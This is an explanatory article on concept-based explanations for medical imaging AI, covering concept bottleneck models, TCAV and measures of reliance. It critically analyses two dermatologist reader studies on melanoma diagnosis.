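# Concept explanations in medical imaging and autonomous driving: how they are used and whether they help people decide

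## What concept explanations are and how their usefulness is measured

A concept explanation accounts for an AI system's output in terms its user already knows. For example, a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions might return "melanoma" with a list of the signs it detected, such as "grey patterns". A self-driving car might slow down and show its driver the words "approaching stopped vehicle". A concept is a property whose name users know, such as a clinical sign or a type of traffic situation, and that engineers have trained a model to detect or have tested it for. Some explanations only list the concepts the model detected, while others also show how much each one contributed to the output.

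Concept explanations are meant to make the outputs of deep neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition, easier to check. Such a network turns an image into a diagnosis through millions of small calculations whose intermediate results have no named meaning, so a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis has no stated reasons to examine. The hope is that a doctor given reasons in clinical terms could check them against the image, accepting the diagnosis if they hold up and rejecting it if they don't. Researchers have tested this with dermatologists, pathologists, sonographers, lung and gut specialists, and people riding in automated cars. Explanations can fail by making people more confident without improving their decisions.

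### Where and what

The usual explanation in medical imaging is a heat map, an overlay that colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, and Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, object that a heat map shows where these regions are but not what in them influenced the output. If the edge of a mole is coloured, the network may have responded to an irregular border, a change of shade or a hair lying across the skin, and the viewer has to guess which.

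Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people could tell from heat maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, then used each network's performance on caption-free pictures to work out whether it depended on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers used heat maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Radiologists have knowledge that narrows the possible answers, so this figure may not apply in clinics. More worryingly, the workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

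A prototype explanation points to stored training examples, or parts of them, that resemble the current case. For example, it might support an estimate that a fetus is about 30 weeks old by showing a similar-looking 30-week fetus from the training data. The viewer must still work out how the two images are alike, whereas a concept explanation names the relevant feature.

### Concept bottleneck models

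One way to get named reasons is to build them into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which the model first predicts concepts from the input and then computes its output from those concepts alone. In symbols,

$$y = f(g(x))$$

where $x$ is the image, $g$ turns it into a short list of concept scores, and $f$ turns the scores into the output $y$. The scores are the bottleneck: nothing else about the image reaches $f$.

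Koh and colleagues tested a bottleneck model on knee x-rays. It predicted a grade of arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate, getting 19.9% wrong against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Bottleneck models also take more labour, because somebody has to label the training images for every concept.

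Engineers can train the two parts separately, so that $f$ learns from the true concept labels, or jointly, with one objective that combines concept errors and output errors. Joint training closed most of the gap on the birds, but it can also shift the concept scores from $g$ towards values that help $f$. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns of the resulting leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the output that the concepts' names do not express.

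An invented lesion shows the arithmetic. Say $g$ returns 0.9 for grey patterns, 0.2 for white lines and 0.7 for an irregular border, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The second part, $f$, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. With weights of 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5 and a bias of −2.5,

$$z = 2.0 \times 0.9 + 2.5 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.7 - 2.5 = 0.85$$

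The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this sum into a probability, here about 0.70. The model puts the chance of melanoma at 70%.

White lines have the largest weight, 2.5, but contribute only 0.5 to this diagnosis, compared with 1.8 for grey patterns and 1.05 for the border. A display that ranks these three reasons by weight would therefore put them in a different order from one that ranks them by contribution. A dermatologist who wants to know why the model gave this diagnosis for this lesion needs the contributions.

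Suppose the dermatologist looks again, decides that the grey is caused by the lighting, and sets its score to 0. The sum falls to −0.95 and the probability to about 0.28, so the model no longer favours melanoma. This is a concept intervention, in which a user changes a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its output. As Koh and colleagues point out, the intervention changes a value inside the model, not the skin itself, so it shows what the model would have concluded without the grey patterns but nothing about biology. They found that correcting the model's concept mistakes substantially improved accuracy, but they simulated the corrections from the known labels. Only tests with real users can show whether working clinicians make equally good corrections.

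Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. In this example, the explanation is perfectly faithful for the step from scores to probability, because it is the calculation itself. But it doesn't show why the lesion got 0.9 for grey patterns. An ordinary deep network, as opaque as any other, computed that score from the pixels.

### Concept activation vectors

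Many hospitals and companies already have a working network and do not want to rebuild it around a bottleneck. Kim and colleagues devised a test for them that checks whether a concept chosen by the user matters to a finished network, without retraining it.

1. Collect images that show the concept, polyps for instance, and a set of random images that serve as a contrast.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. For an image $x$ these form a long list of numbers, $a(x)$, which one can treat as a point in space.
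3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two clouds of points. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector, $v_C$. Its length is 1.
4. Take an image of the class in question, say "abnormal", and compute how the network's score for that class, $h_k$, would change if the activations moved a tiny step in the direction of the concept:

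$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

5. Repeat this for every image of the class and compute the share for which the change is positive. This is the TCAV score (the letters stand for "testing with concept activation vectors"):

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with } S_C(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images}}$$

For a layer with two neurons, suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient $\nabla h_k$, which lists how strongly the class score responds to each neuron, is (3, −1). Then $S_C$ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0. Because this is positive, more of the concept would raise the class score. If $S_C$ is positive for 40 out of 50 images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

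Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and discards the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The score counts the direction of each change but not its size, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the concept accounts for 80% of a prediction. It also describes a whole class of images, whereas a bottleneck model explains its prediction for an individual patient. The score is therefore more useful for finding general patterns in a network's predictions than for a single consultation. For example, when Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they found that one type of aneurysm, a sign of a higher grade, had a fairly high score for the mild grade. The network did often grade mild cases too high.

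A low concept score is weaker evidence than a high one. Storås and colleagues tested a network that sorts images of the gut into normal and abnormal. The polyp concept scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, as a doctor would want, and the presence of a surgical instrument came out as insignificant. But when they pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on the abnormal images dropped from 0.943 to 0.783, which showed that the network was responding to instruments and the concept test had failed to detect it.

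### The right comparison

To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare people who see the AI's prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. If dermatologists diagnose better with a prediction and an explanation than they did on their own, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement.

How useful explanations appear depends on whether people working with an AI are compared with people alone or with the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, while the AI scored 87.0% by itself. People improved by following the AI some of the time, but they would have improved more by always following it.

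Their own experiments used an AI about as accurate as the participants. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Unaided, they were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words, reached 88%. Accuracy with explanations was therefore six points higher than that of unaided people, but no higher than with the AI's answer and confidence alone. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

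This result concerns highlighted words rather than named concepts, so it does not settle anything about melanoma. However, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added no further benefit over predictions alone. In contrast, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations did help people catch errors. It attributes earlier failures to explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. A concept such as "irregular border" might help because a dermatologist can check for it quickly, but confirming this would require data from dermatologists.

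### Six things to measure

"The explanation helped" can mean several things, and studies often measure one and talk about another.

| Measure | What it captures | How studies obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether final decisions are right | Share of correct decisions, or average error for estimates such as fetal age |
| Confidence | How sure people are of their own decisions | A rating after each case, often from 1 to 5 |
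| Trust | People's attitude towards the system | Agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" |
| Reliance | How far decisions follow the system's output | Share of decisions that match the output, or that change towards it |
| Overreliance | Following the output when it is wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accept |
| Quality of mental model | Whether people's beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next are correct | People predict its output on new cases, or describe how it works, and researchers check the answers |

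Plain accuracy is misleading when disease is rare. If 10 lesions in 100 are melanomas, a doctor who calls every lesion harmless is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the diseased cases judged correctly and the healthy cases judged correctly. This doctor gets 0% of the melanomas and 100% of the harmless lesions right, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

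People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may highly trust a system merely because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Questionnaires about concept explanations have a further problem, because people can trust the detected concepts and the final label to different degrees. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) acknowledges that its trust questionnaire did not separate the two. For reasons like these, some researchers infer trust from behaviour. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw concepts but could not change them agreed with the model 81% of the time, which was 11 percentage points above the model's accuracy. The study treats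 this as a sign of overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. With those figures, the experts must have agreed with a wrong answer in at least 11 of every 100 cases. Agreement at or below the model's accuracy would not show whether people overtrusted it, since they could still be agreeing with its wrong answers and rejecting its right ones.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. A doctor who says "melanoma" after the AI has said "melanoma" may have thought so from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Many studies therefore record a decision before the AI's output appears and another one after it, and look at the cases where the person and the AI differ at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches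 to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI is right and the person is initially wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where they are initially right and the AI is wrong. An explanation that helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice would raise at least one of these measures without lowering the other.

For estimates on a continuous scale there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. Nicolson and colleagues, who work on fetal age, define it as

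$$\frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a sonographer first estimates a gestational age of 20 weeks, sees the AI's estimate of 24 and settles on 23, her weight of advice is 0.75. This doesn't measure whether she was right to move. Nicolson and colleagues count a move towards the AI's estimate as overreliance if that estimate was further from the truth than the person's own first estimate.

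Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who are asked to decide before seeing the AI's output may stick to their first decision, and that in many workplaces people see the output from the start.

A good mental model of an AI system should help people anticipate its errors, but Bansal and colleagues caution that the explanation that performs best when people are tested on predicting the system's output may not perform best when they are tested on their decisions.

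### A hundred cases

Schoeffer and colleagues relate reliance to accuracy by counting correct decisions as the correct outputs that people follow plus the wrong outputs that they override. A second invented example shows what this total can leave out.

Doctors diagnose 100 cases with advice from an AI. Each case has two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects the AI's wrong answer gives the right one. Without explanations, the doctors follow 80% of the AI's correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice.

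| | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 followed + 10 overridden = 74 right | 48 followed + 20 overridden = 68 right |
| With explanations | 72 followed + 6 overridden = 78 right | 54 followed + 12 overridden = 66 right |

The explanations appear to help by four points with the better AI and do harm by two points with the weaker one, although the doctors behave the same way in both columns. The explanations made them more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so whether this helps depends on how often the AI is right. In this example, the gains and losses balance when the AI is right two thirds of the time, because each percentage point of correct advice brings a gain of 0.1 points and each percentage point of wrong advice brings a loss of 0.2.

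An average gain can therefore hide overreliance. Reporting only the rise from 74 to 78 would be accurate, but it would omit that the doctors now accept 14 of the AI's 20 errors, up from 10, and that the AI alone would have scored 80. Experimenters also usually choose the cases, which determines how often the AI's advice is wrong. Adding a few easy cases to the sample makes the same explanation look better.

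In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement gave no indication of whether the AI was right. People who saw the sources agree still followed the advice more, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. The researchers had to analyse the cases where the AI was right and wrong separately to tell whether people were judging better or had only been persuaded.

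### Three ways to run the study

In a reader study, clinicians judge a set of images with different kinds of support. These studies differ in what each clinician sees and when.

In a fixed-order study, every participant completes the same stages in the same order. Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate fetal age from 65 images, first without AI, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. This design compares each participant with themselves, which matters when people differ widely in skill, and no one sees an explanation before working without one. The drawback is that the explanation always comes last, when participants have already practised twice and may be bored. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants grew more confident in the final stage simply because they were doing the task for the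 third time.

A within-person study in the stricter sense also has everyone work with and without explanations, but it varies the order or the cases between participants. Half the dermatologists might get explanations on lesions 1 to 50 and the other half on lesions 51 to 100. Practice then affects both conditions about equally. What people learn from the explanations can still affect how they judge later cases without them. A doctor who has noticed that the model reacts to hairs will keep watching for hairs when the explanations are gone, which shrinks the measured difference.

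A between-group study avoids the spillover by randomly assigning each participant to one condition for the whole experiment, as Bansal and colleagues did. (Mishra and colleagues combined the two methods by varying what the AI revealed between groups while showing every participant cases of agreement and of disagreement.) Between-group studies need many participants, because random assignment evens out differences in skill only when the groups are large. Bansal and colleagues could recruit around 100 people per group online because anyone can judge a beer review. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A researcher studying sonographers may be able to recruit only ten, and in two groups of five, a single exceptional reader can produce the whole difference between the groups.

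## Melanoma diagnosis: two experiments with dermatologists

A group at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg ran two reader studies of concept explanations for melanoma, with 116 and 76 participants. In the first, explanations made participants more confident but did not measurably improve their diagnoses. In the second, diagnoses improved slightly.

Both studies concern telling melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, from a nevus, or mole. The two can look very similar when a melanoma is at an early stage. Dermatologists examine such lesions through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying glass that shows structures below the skin's surface.

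### A classifier that counts signs

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, started from the signs that dermatologists already look for. They compiled ten criteria for melanoma and eight for nevi. Four of the melanoma criteria have an opposite on the nevus side:

| Feature | Suggests melanoma | Suggests nevus |
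|---|---|---|
| Radial lines or finger-like projections at the edge | Around part of the lesion | Around all of it |
| Blood vessels | Several shapes | One shape |
| Parallel lines on palms and soles | On the ridges of the skin | In the furrows |
| Pigment at the scar of an earlier removal | Spreads beyond the scar | Stays within it |

The other melanoma criteria are thick net-like or branching lines, an off-centre area without structure, grey patterns, black dots or clumps near the edge, white lines or areas, and, on the face, pigment that invades the openings of hair follicles. A nevus may have a single pattern and colour, several in a symmetrical arrangement, or an asymmetric mixture of patterns with none of the melanoma signs. The last nevus criterion, "melanoma simulator", is more a judgement about the lesion than a description of its appearance.

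Fourteen dermatologists applied this list to 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They knew each diagnosis in advance, selected the criteria that justified it and outlined the matching regions. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. Where they selected different criteria, the researchers kept all of them. Someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may look harder for grey patterns, so the "grey patterns" label may partly reflect the diagnosis, which would be a form of leakage.

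The network learned to predict the criteria from the images. A fixed rule then diagnosed melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma criteria, and nevus otherwise. This is a concept bottleneck model whose second part counts the melanoma criteria, giving each the same weight. When the network has found exactly two, removing either changes the diagnosis to nevus. Chanda and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms, and because it resembles a checklist that dermatologists already use.

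During training, the researchers also penalised the network when the regions that influenced a criterion differed from the dermatologists' outlines. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on 200 lesions it had not seen, against 80% for an ordinary network of the same type. By a heat-map measure, the average pixel inside the lesion influenced the model 35.9 times as much as the average pixel outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Rulers and pen marks usually lie outside the lesion, so the model probably depended less on them.

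For each sign shown, the doctor saw its name and an outline around the region that had most influenced the score. The researchers had first considered the usual coloured heat map, but the two dermatologists they consulted complained that it hid the lesion. The text also indicated whether the evidence for a sign was strong, meaning a score above 0.7, or weaker. The doctor saw every sign that scored above 0.7. If none did, the doctor saw only the sign with the highest score, even though the model needed at least two signs to diagnose melanoma.

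### Three rounds with the same lesions

The experiment ran from July to December 2022. Each participant judged 15 images, made up of seven melanomas, seven nevi and one unannounced repeat. The researchers divided the participants into 14 groups with different images, so the study covered 196 lesions.

Participants judged their images three times, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers did not tell them that the images were the same. In the first round they worked without AI, selected criteria for their diagnosis and outlined them on the image. In the second round they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation. In both rounds with AI they knew how well it detected melanomas and nevi in general. The 116 people who finished were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one specialist nurse. Seven of them came from a pilot study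 and skipped the first round, so comparisons with unaided work cover the other 109.

| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63% | 67.9% |
| Mean confidence, 1 to 10 | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Mean trust, 1 to 10 | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Accuracy rose by 6.1 points when participants saw the AI's diagnosis and by another 0.9 points when they also saw the explanation. The p-value for the second increase was 0.34, so if explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time. With explanations, 52 participants did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 scored the same. Comparing only the first and last rounds would have shown a seven-point gain for "explainable AI", although nearly all of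 that gain occurred with the diagnosis alone.

The AI alone still scored higher than the doctors it assisted. A participant who copied its answer every time would have scored about 81%.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

Participants agreed with the AI more often when they saw explanations, a statistically significant increase of 2.4 points on average (p = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.126, 95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The data are therefore compatible with either no added overreliance or quite a lot of it. The experiment could not easily distinguish between these possibilities because an AI that is right 81% of the time makes only about three mistakes in 15 images.

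The published averages allow a rough reconstruction of what the explanations did. It assumes 100 cases, of which the AI gets 81 right:

| | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed, out of 81 | 65 | 67 |
| Wrong outputs followed, out of 19 | 12 | 13 |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 | 73 |

The last row is close to the accuracy that Chanda and colleagues measured, so the assumption seems reasonable. On these figures, the explanations led participants to agree with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the rate of agreement rose more when it was wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly because correct outputs were four times as common. If participants had used the explanations to catch errors, they would have followed fewer wrong outputs.

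The 63% may include cases in which participants reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists are also less accurate on images that AI systems misclassify, plausibly because those images are hard. Difficulty cannot explain the rise from 63% to 67.9%, however, because the lesions were the same in both rounds.

### Confidence and trust

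Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI by 17.52% (both p < 0.0001). The article's title refers to these increases, which look large compared with the 0.9-point change in accuracy.

The raw ratings rose much less. Judging from the mean scores reported for subsets of the images, trust rose from about 6.72 to 6.95 on the ten-point scale and confidence from about 7.52 to 7.78, roughly a quarter of a point, or 3.5%, each. The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images, which favours increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (50%), the average change is a 25% gain, although the mean rating is the same. The increases are real, but a quarter of a point describes their size better than 17.52%.

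Participants' trust in the AI depended far more on whether its diagnosis matched their own. Over both rounds with AI, they rated their trust at 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they differed.

Showing the model's uncertainty had no visible effect on trust, although it is meant to help doctors recognise when to discount the output. For 29% of the judgements in the third round, the model had found no sign with a score above 0.7, and participants saw a warning that the evidence was weaker. They rated their trust at 6.96 in those cases and at 6.95 in the rest. Their confidence in their own diagnosis was slightly lower when the AI was uncertain, at 7.69 against 7.82.

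### Shared reasons and experience

Participants had selected criteria in the first round, so the researchers could compare a doctor's reasons with the model's. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared criteria divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a doctor and the model each name three criteria and share one, the score is 2 × 1 / 6, or 0.33.

The average overlap between a doctor's list of signs and the model's was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment because the average between two doctors who looked at the same image was 0.28. But both averages are low, and both medians were close to zero, so in about half the pairings the two lists had almost nothing in common. Doctors often disagreed with each other on why a lesion was a melanoma or a nevus. A dermatologist checking the model's reasons would therefore often see a sign they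 had not picked, even when both had the diagnosis right.

The participants' and the model's reasons overlapped more when both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23). For melanomas, participants also tended to trust the AI more when its reasons resembled theirs (correlation 0.23), but for nevi the correlation was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that the "melanoma simulator" label was the cause. One annotator had selected it for most of the nevi, so the model learned to give it as its most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus, and many participants did not accept that reason.

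Participants with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2, p = 0.03). People who said they rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy of any group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Perhaps a reason such as "polymorphous vessels" helps only someone who can look for it. The second experiment did not find this pattern (correlation −0.08), but its researchers measured experience by years of practice, not by how often people used a dermatoscope. HospiMedica's account of an MIT-led experiment, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), also describes effects that vary with expertise.

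### The eye-tracking experiment

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) ran a second experiment between December 2023 and June 2024, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They recorded where participants looked so that their evidence of how doctors use explanations would not depend on ratings.

They also changed the classifier. The earlier model could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated with criteria. The new one has two outputs on a shared network, one for the criteria and one for the diagnosis, and the diagnosis output could also learn from images without annotations. Balanced accuracy rose to 86.5% on the main test set and was 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of training.

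The change that produced this gain also made the explanations less faithful. The first model based its diagnosis on a count of the signs it detected, so those signs were the reason for the diagnosis. The second model has a separate output for the diagnosis, which no longer depends on the criteria scores, but the display still presents the signs as reasons. A sample that Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) printed in the study's preprint begins "The AI predicted Melanoma because of" and then names radial lines at part of the edge. Both outputs draw on the same network, so the radial lines may well have influenced the diagnosis, but the design does not guarantee that they did.

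Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with the diagnosis and an explanation. There was no round without AI. Most took part at home while software tracked their eyes through a webcam, but 25 took part in person and wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, which is more precise.

| | Readers | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
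|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 2.8 points overall. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The increase in the device group was similar in size but not significant by itself, and 25 people are too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

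The eye-tracking results concern fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. Participants made more of them when they disagreed with the AI:

| Mean fixations per image | Agreed, diagnosis only | Disagreed, diagnosis only | Agreed, with explanation | Disagreed, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated device | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

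The webcam and the device gave very different totals but the same pattern. These dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they did not simply accept or dismiss its answer. Fixation data cannot show what they were thinking, or whether harder lesions caused both the disagreement and the longer looks.

Participants made more fixations with explanations in every comparison, as one would expect when there is more on the screen. DKFZ nevertheless announced significantly less fatigue and reduced effort in difficult cases in its press release, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists in melanoma*. This claim is probably based on a correlation. With the diagnosis alone, participants made slightly more fixations on lesions that divided opinion (correlation 0.14), and with explanations this link disappeared (0.01).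 But that happened only when the researchers pooled the webcam and device data. The correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.13 in the webcam data and rose from 0.11 to 0.13 in the more precise device data. Nobody measured fatigue, and in the article itself Chanda and colleagues write that explanations did not reduce the mental load but perhaps redirected it.

### Less than half an image

Each reader diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain of 2.8 percentage points equals about 0.45 more correct diagnoses per reader. Across all 76 readers, that is about 34 more correct diagnoses out of 1,216. A gain this small could still matter if it held for every suspicious mole, but its size makes the result sensitive to details of the experiment.

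The study used 48 images of lesions in three sets of 16, and about 25 dermatologists judged each set. The whole gain could have come from three lesions, if the explanations had led a dozen dermatologists to switch to the correct answer on each and had made no difference on the other 45. The statistical test compared each dermatologist's own answers, so it can indicate whether the result would hold for other dermatologists but not whether it would hold for other lesions.

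The article doesn't report how often readers agreed with wrong outputs, but the change can be estimated for the device group. Its 25 readers made 400 diagnoses in each condition. Without explanations, they agreed with the AI in 342 cases and were right in 336. With explanations, they agreed in 355 and were right in about 345. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, 13 more agreements and nine more correct answers mean that readers followed about 11 more of the AI's correct outputs and about two more of its wrong ones. That ratio is better than in the first experiment, where the same calculation gives roughly two to one, but it doesn't indicate that explanations helped readers reject errors.

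### Why the second result looked better

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations improved accuracy in 2025 and not in 2024.

One difference is the amount of information: readers in the second experiment saw only the explanation in which the model was most confident, whereas those in the first seem to have sometimes seen several. According to the later article, the first experiment showed every explanation, including doubtful ones, but the methods section of the 2024 article describes a display that left out doubtful signs unless there was nothing stronger to show. A single, more reliable reason could well be easier to use, but no experiment has yet varied the number of reasons while keeping everything else the same.

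The better classifier would explain the improvement only indirectly, because readers saw its diagnosis in both rounds and its quality should have raised their accuracy in both. It could still have widened the gap between rounds, since anything that makes people follow an AI more often helps them more when the AI is more often right. In that case, the improvement would come from persuasion, and it would shrink in a clinic where the classifier performed as it did on the outside images, at 76.9%.

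The task was also simpler in 2025, when participants gave only a diagnosis. In 2024 they rated their confidence and trust as well, but they did this both with and without explanations, so the extra work could account for the different results only if it interfered with reading explanations in particular. A more important difference may be that the 2024 participants had begun by selecting criteria for every lesion themselves, so a display of criteria may have added less for them.

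Practice alone could also have produced the pattern that the two studies found, regardless of the quality of the explanations. In both experiments everyone saw explanations last, which was on their third look at the images in 2024 and their second in 2025. If people improve most between their first and second attempts, because they have got used to the images and the software, that improvement would look like an effect of the explanations in the 2025 study. In the 2024 study it would be part of the 6.1-point rise attributed to the AI's diagnosis.

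Chanda and colleagues respond to part of this worry by citing research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, which makes it less likely that readers remembered individual lesions. But readers may still have improved with practice, or changed how carefully they worked, which the researchers list as a limitation. The study could have controlled for these effects by giving half the readers the explanations first, or by adding a group that saw the plain diagnosis twice.

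The difference between the two studies' results may also be due to chance, even though only one result was statistically significant. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published p-values puts the standard error of the 1.9-point gap at about 1.4. If the true gains were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The share of readers who improved was even more similar, at 60% in 2024 and 63% in 2025 among those whose accuracy changed when explanations appeared. Both studies are consistent with a true benefit of one or two points. They are also consistent with no benefit, because neither design separates the effect of explanations from that of practice.

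### From half-melanoma image sets to a clinic

About half the lesions in both experiments were melanomas. This is sensible with only 15 or 16 images, since a realistic mixture might not include any. But it means the percentages can't be used to predict results in a clinic.

In a hypothetical clinic, 20 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the rest are moles. If its doctors correctly identified melanomas and moles at the same rate, 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them, then explanations would help them find about half a melanoma more per 1,000 lesions and raise 27 fewer false alarms. They would still raise about 170 false alarms to find 16 or 17 melanomas. In the experiments, by contrast, about five in six "melanoma" verdicts would have been right at 82.7% accuracy.

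The figures in clinical practice would differ again, because every lesion in the studies had been biopsied, which means somebody had found it suspicious, while most lesions in practice are plainly harmless. The readers also had no patient history, so they couldn't ask whether a mole had changed, and they couldn't compare it with the patient's other moles.

Balanced accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight when there are equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, although a missed melanoma is far worse for the patient. The 2024 experiment let participants answer "nevus (excise)" if they thought a lesion was harmless but would remove it to be safe. The analysis counted this answer as a plain nevus, so a doctor who chose it for a melanoma was marked wrong, even though the melanoma would have been removed.

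Such image sets can test whether adding an explanation changes the decisions the same people make about the same lesions, which is a fair first test of a design. If explanations didn't help people who had time to study difficult images, there would be little reason to expect them to help in a busy clinic. If explanations did help with images, researchers would still need to confirm the benefit with patients.

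### Trials and related studies since

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with the order of the rounds balanced. There also appears to be no prospective trial (one that follows patients as they come in) comparing AI advice with and without concept explanations.

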